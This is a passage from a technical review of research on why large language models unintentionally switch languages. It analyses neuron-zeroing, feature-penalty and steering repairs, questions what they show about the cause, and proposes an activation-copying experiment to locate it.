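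Conversations that involve two languages are harder. *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context* (Oh, Yoo and Oh) found that even the best of the leading models it tested often answered prompts mixing English and Korean in an unexpected language. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested five models on 182 conversations in which the user changes language partway through. When the user moved from English to another language, the models replied in the new language 89% to 99% of the time. When the user moved back to English, GPT-5 switched back more than 95% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ did so less than 8% of the time and otherwise kept using the earlier language. Task accuracy hardly changed. The models seem to differ in their defaults rather than to lose control of their output language, so whether some switches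 count as "unintended" depends on what one thinks the user expected.

### One wrong token

The first token in the wrong language is called the confusion point. In Llama 3, it usually comes early in the answer. About 60% of lines were in the wrong language, and 63.5% of answers contained at least one such line. If answers have similar numbers of lines, about 95% of the lines in those answers were in the wrong language, so most failures must begin on the first line.

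Nie and colleagues replaced the token at the confusion point with the one the multilingual copy produced for the same prompt, then let Llama 3 continue. They also set 100 neurons to zero. The table gives the share of lines in the right language.

| Language | No change | One token replaced | 100 neurons zeroed | Multilingual copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77% | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| Chinese | 24% | 64% | 89% | 94% |
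| Hindi | 16% | 48% | 83% | 98% |
| German | 23% | 62% | 81% | 100% |
| Turkish | 38% | 56% | 57% | 97% |
| Korean | 24% | 49% | 40% | 100% |
| Average, 14 languages | 36% | 71% | 78% | 98% |

Replacing a single token doubled the average. Llama 3 can therefore often keep writing in a language once it has started, which suggests that its main problem is choosing the language, not producing it. The test measures only the language of the answers, not their quality.

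### Where the failure becomes visible

To see when the choice goes wrong, the team used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. They read out each layer's ten most likely next tokens at the token just before the confusion point, then counted how many were in English and how many were in the target language. They did the same for answers that stayed in the right language.

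English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both successful and failed answers. Tokens in the target language overtook them in the last few layers only in the successful answers. The researchers conclude that a failed transition in the last layers causes the confusion.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because they sorted the answers by the language that Llama 3 went on to write, so the last layers would differ anyway. The signal for Turkish might already have been too weak at layer 15, but in directions that the lens can't read, so it affected the ranking only when the model began to choose words. Training a language probe on the middle layers and comparing its results for failed and successful prompts would help settle this.

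### Editing 100 neurons

To find the neurons responsible, the team measured how much each one raised the probability of the first wrong token, *w*:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + A + v) - \log p(w \mid h + A)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state that enters a layer, *A* is what attention adds, and *v* is what the neuron adds. The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. This is partly because the measure converts the hidden state directly into word probabilities and skips all later layers, so an early neuron that acts through those layers scores low.

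The researchers then chose 100 neurons in three ways and set their activations to zero while the model wrote:

| How they chose the neurons | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 35.7% |
| Most often among the 300 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt | 35.8% |
| Highest total score | 67.1% |
| Largest drop in score after multilingual training | 77.8% |

Llama 3 has about 459,000 neurons, so 100 is roughly 0.02% of them. The first set is a useful control because it has the same number of neurons and they all raise the probability of wrong tokens, yet zeroing them had no effect. The best method requires a copy of the model that no longer has the problem, and it beat the total score in only 10 of the 14 languages.

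The edited model came within ten points of the multilingual copy in only four of the 14 languages, and in Korean it was 60 points behind. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the edit is equal to multilingual training in most languages.

The side effects were small. Average XNLI accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, and accuracy on a sentiment test fell from 98.4% to 98.2%. Neurons chosen on one set of prompts also worked on another, where the share of correct lines rose from 39.9% to 74.3%. Perplexity, measured with another language model, fell from 25.8 to 21.8, which suggests the edited answers were more fluent. But many of the original answers were in English and the edited ones were not, so the perplexity comparison is partly between different languages.

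By definition, these neurons promote the word that begins the switch, which is usually English. Zeroing them makes that word less likely and other candidates more likely. The number of target-language tokens among the ten most likely rose from 2.0 to 3.4, and their combined probability rose from 24.5% to 36.8%. The neurons may therefore only promote English, and the part of the model that should have favoured Turkish may lie elsewhere.

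### Competition between meaning and language

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, an ICML 2026 case study, offers a different explanation based on two interacting processes. Small groups of neurons maintain the target language, while a second process represents the answer's meaning across languages. The model tends to switch languages when the second process becomes too influential and weakens control over the language.

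An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a French answer has reached the word for "dog". The meaning process adds 2 to the score of *chien* and 4 to the score of *dog*, because English was more common in training. The language process adds 3 to *chien*. *Chien* then has a score of 5 and *dog* has 4, so softmax gives *chien* 73% of the probability that the two words share. If the meaning process doubles in strength, the scores become 7 and 8, and *chien*'s share falls to 27%.

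The language process contributes as much as before, so it did not cause the switch. But raising its contribution from 3 to 5 brings the French word's probability back to 73%. Strengthening the language neurons can therefore correct a failure that began in the meaning process.

The case study tests a repair of this kind, training only a very small set of language neurons, and reports that it reduces switching. *Spontaneous Language Switching in LLMs* (apnea, 2026), a set of notes on GitHub, gives figures from an earlier version of the study, in which the researchers trained about 0.019% of the neurons and the switching rate fell by 20.8%. About four in five switches would then have remained. These may have a cause outside the language neurons, but the training may also have been too weak.

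### Harder problems, more mixing

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, switch languages more often on harder problems, as expected if demanding content can override language control. Wang and colleagues gave twelve of these models logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles had two to eight characters and were written in six languages. They measured mixing by the entropy of the languages across the lines of reasoning, which is zero if every line is in the same language.

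Mixing mostly increased with the number of characters, and it also increased with the educational level of mathematics questions. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the entropy was 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high school and 0.39 for college. Science and mathematics questions produced more mixing than humanities questions on which the models were about equally accurate, so difficulty isn't the only factor.

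Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also increased mixing. On the puzzles, entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23 in Llama 3.3, and from 0.10 to 0.18 and from 0.17 to 0.26 in two Qwen models. The researchers suspect that the training data was mostly in English and Chinese.

They also used the logit lens to record the script of the most likely token in each layer. For Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the hidden layers, and Devanagari appeared only near the final layer. On harder puzzles, the share of Latin script rose in the hidden layers and in the written reasoning. The correlations between these two shares ranged from 0.72 to 0.996 for Arabic and Hindi in three models.

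Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing reflects the scripts a model prefers internally. The correlations alone are weak support for this, since each covers only seven difficulty levels. Any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly, whether or not one influences the other.

In another experiment, the researchers blocked all tokens outside a chosen script while the model reasoned, but did not restrict the final answer. Limiting the reasoning to Latin letters raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by between 44% and 115% relative to its original value. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles also improved with Latin or Chinese characters, while accuracy on English, French and Chinese puzzles was highest in their own script. A reasoning model that switches out of Hindi may therefore be moving to a language in which it reasons better. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*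 (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) proposes a way to teach reasoning models to code-switch.

### Features that rise before a stray word

Other switches affect only a word or two, as when an English answer begins "LLMs are AI 系统", where 系统 is Chinese for "system". In *SASFT*, Deng and colleagues looked for such cases in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, counting any answer that contained a character in the unwanted script. Stray Chinese was rare in answers in all six languages they tested, and most common in Thai and Arabic.

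They then measured the models' Chinese feature on the tokens around each switch, using its value before ReLU, which can be negative. The value rose before the first Chinese token and was high on the token just before it. This rise may be an early sign of the switch but, as with the foreign nouns in the team's earlier study, it may just reflect the word the model is about to output. A rise several tokens earlier, relative to the same positions in answers that never switched, would be better evidence that the feature helps cause the switch.

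Next, the team subtracted a multiple of the Chinese feature's direction from the final layer at the token before the switch. Larger multiples prevented more switches, but subtracting the English feature had little effect. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of sparse dictionaries for Qwen models, reports the same pattern. The researchers needed large subtractions, which they attribute to related features in earlier layers.

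Their lasting repair is a change to the training loss. For text in any language *j* other than the unwanted language *L*, they add a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reduce} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \in S_L} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - \alpha_j\big)\right]$$

$S_L$ is the set of features for the unwanted language, $f_s(x)$ is a feature's value before ReLU, and $\alpha_j$ is its average on text in language *j*. If a Chinese feature averages −1 on English text, a value of 2 adds a penalty of 3, and a value of −2 adds nothing. Training can change any of the model's weights to reduce this penalty.

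The team compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with a simpler method that directly penalises the probability of tokens in the unwanted language. They trained each model on two amounts of data and tested switches into Chinese, Russian and Korean. The table gives the average share of answers that contained a switch.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Penalty on tokens | Penalty on features |
|---|---|---|---|
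| Gemma-2-2B | 1.15% | 0.66% | 0.37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51% | 0.47% | 0.19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67% | 0.38% | 0.29% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.41% | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47% | 0.35% | 0.26% |

The feature penalty at least halved switching in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but in only three of the six for Llama. In Llama, the token penalty achieved nearly four fifths of the feature penalty's reduction without using any features. The features helped much more in Gemma-2-9B, where penalising tokens did almost nothing.

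Applying the penalty in several layers worked better than applying it in one, and a single layer worked less well the further it was from the output. For Chinese, using several features also worked better than using one. A single late feature therefore doesn't seem to account for all the switching this training can prevent. As a side effect, Llama's scores on seven benchmarks changed by between −2.3 and +4.1 points.

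### Steering along the first principal component

Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, ran translated sentences through Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and found the single direction in each layer along which the hidden states varied most. In the final layer, a token's position along this direction, the first principal component, was enough to tell two languages apart with 96% to 100% accuracy. English and Spanish were the hardest pair to separate.

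They steered the last two layers with

$$\tilde h = h + s\,\big((h-\bar h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where *v* is the direction, $\bar h$ is the average state and *s* is the strength. If *p* is the token's original position along *v*, its new position is $(1+s)p$. At *s* = −1, the token moves to the midpoint between the languages. At *s* = −5, the strongest setting they tried, it lands on the opposite side, four times as far out. The formula contains no target language, so a token that was already on the English side would also cross over. This may be one reason why small changes in *s* could turn fluent text into repetition.

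The test texts began in English and switched to another language after about ten words, and the aim was to make the model continue in English. The researchers scored Llama's continuations with an index of code-switching:

| Second language | Without steering | With the strength that cut mixing most |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Hindi | 0.81 | 0.01 |

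The index for ordinary English input was 0.02, so the Russian and Hindi results are lower than normal. These low values may not mean that steering succeeded, since a model that repeats one English word also avoids mixing languages. Steering also didn't fully restore the English predictions. For Chinese, only 24% of Llama's 50 most likely next tokens matched those it gave for the all-English text, up from 4% without steering.

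The larger problem is that these switches were not really unintended, since someone who reads ten words of English followed by ten of Chinese would reasonably expect more Chinese. The experiment shows that a single direction can override the language of the recent text, as Srivastav's language axis did, but it does not show that a fault along this direction causes models to switch spontaneously.

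In Qwen, the best setting for English and Hindi was +5, which pushes tokens further out on the side they are already on. The researchers take this to mean that the largest source of variation was something other than language, although the same component could still classify the two languages accurately.

### Why the repairs do not reveal the cause

| | Unit changed | How many | Layers | Effect | Side effects |
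|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Neurons, set to zero | 100 | Mostly the last | Right-language lines up from 36% to 78% in Llama 3 (8B) | XNLI down 1.5 points |
| *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* | Language neurons, trained | About 0.019% in an earlier version | – | Switching down 20.8% in the earlier version | Most of the model stays unchanged |
| Deng and colleagues | Features, used to guide training | The top features for a language | Several, counted from the last | Answers with a switch down from 0.67% to 0.29% in Llama-3.1-8B | Benchmarks changed by −2.3 to +4.1 points |
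| Goncharov and colleagues | A direction, used for steering | One per layer | Last two | Index down from 0.64 to 0.03 for Chinese in Llama-3.2-1B | Repetition at strong settings |

The effects in this table aren't comparable. Llama 3 wrote most of its non-English answers in the wrong language, while the stray words appeared in about one in 150 of Llama 3.1's answers. Goncharov's team created the switches themselves. These failures may well have different causes.

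Even for a single kind of failure, success with neurons, features and directions would not show which of them was at fault, because all three can make the same change to the hidden state. If neuron *k* adds the vector $c_k$, zeroing a set *S* of neurons moves the hidden state along a language direction *u* by

$$-\sum_{k \in S} c_k \cdot u$$

If 100 neurons each add 0.05 in the English direction *u*, zeroing them moves the state 5 units away from English. Subtracting 5*u* has the same effect along that direction, and so does lowering a feature that points the same way. *Neural FOXP2* likewise locates language control in a small set of neurons and describes it as acting through a few directions across a range of layers. The choice of units also need not be unique, as the three kinds of feature set in *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* showed.

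The original fault could also lie outside all these units. For example, an attention head in layer 12 might fail to pass on that the question is in Turkish. The late layers would then receive too weak a signal for Turkish, and the model would answer in English. Zeroing late English neurons, subtracting an English feature or steering towards Turkish could each make it answer in Turkish without repairing the head.

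Some repairs don't change the model's internal units. *Language Confusion Gate* adds a small filter that predicts which group of languages is appropriate and blocks tokens outside that group when necessary. It works because tokens in the right language are usually already among the most likely candidates. A successful repair therefore doesn't necessarily show what caused the error. Replacing one token of the answer also left the internal units unchanged, and it raised Llama 3's average to 71%, not far below the 78% from editing 100 neurons.

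### A comparison that could locate the cause

A better test could copy activations between Llama 3 (8B) and its multilingual version, from the model that succeeds on a prompt to the one that fails. The two models have the same structure, and on many prompts only one succeeds. Their neurons probably still have similar roles, since language-specific neurons largely stayed the same during alignment training in the model that Zhang and colleagues studied. Nie's team used this pair to choose neurons but then set their activations to zero, whereas copying would give them values that a working model uses.

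The test could go as follows:

1. Choose prompts that Llama 3 answers in English and the copy answers in the right language. Use half to select units and the other half to measure the effect.
2. At the last token of the prompt, measure how far apart the two models' hidden states lie along the language direction.
3. Copy the activations of the 10 most important neurons from the successful model into the failing one, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Do the same with the top language features, and with the hidden state's position along the language direction.
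4. Repeat this in each layer, and include the outputs of attention heads.
5. Compare each change with a random one that moves the hidden state equally far.
6. Copy the same units in the other direction, to see whether they make the successful model fail.

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* offers a possible common standard for matching the sizes of the changes: the smallest change that moves a hidden state into the target language's region.

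Suppose the two models lie 5 units apart along the language direction. If copying the natural values of 100 neurons from the working model into the failing one closes 4 units and restores the right language, and the reverse copy makes the working model fail, the fault is localised in those neurons. If the copy closes only half a unit, the neurons would need ten times their natural change to close the whole gap. Amplifying them that much could still repair the answer, but most of the missing signal would come from elsewhere. If copying the output of a single attention head in layer 12 restores both the late neurons and the answer, the late neurons were only passing on an earlier error.
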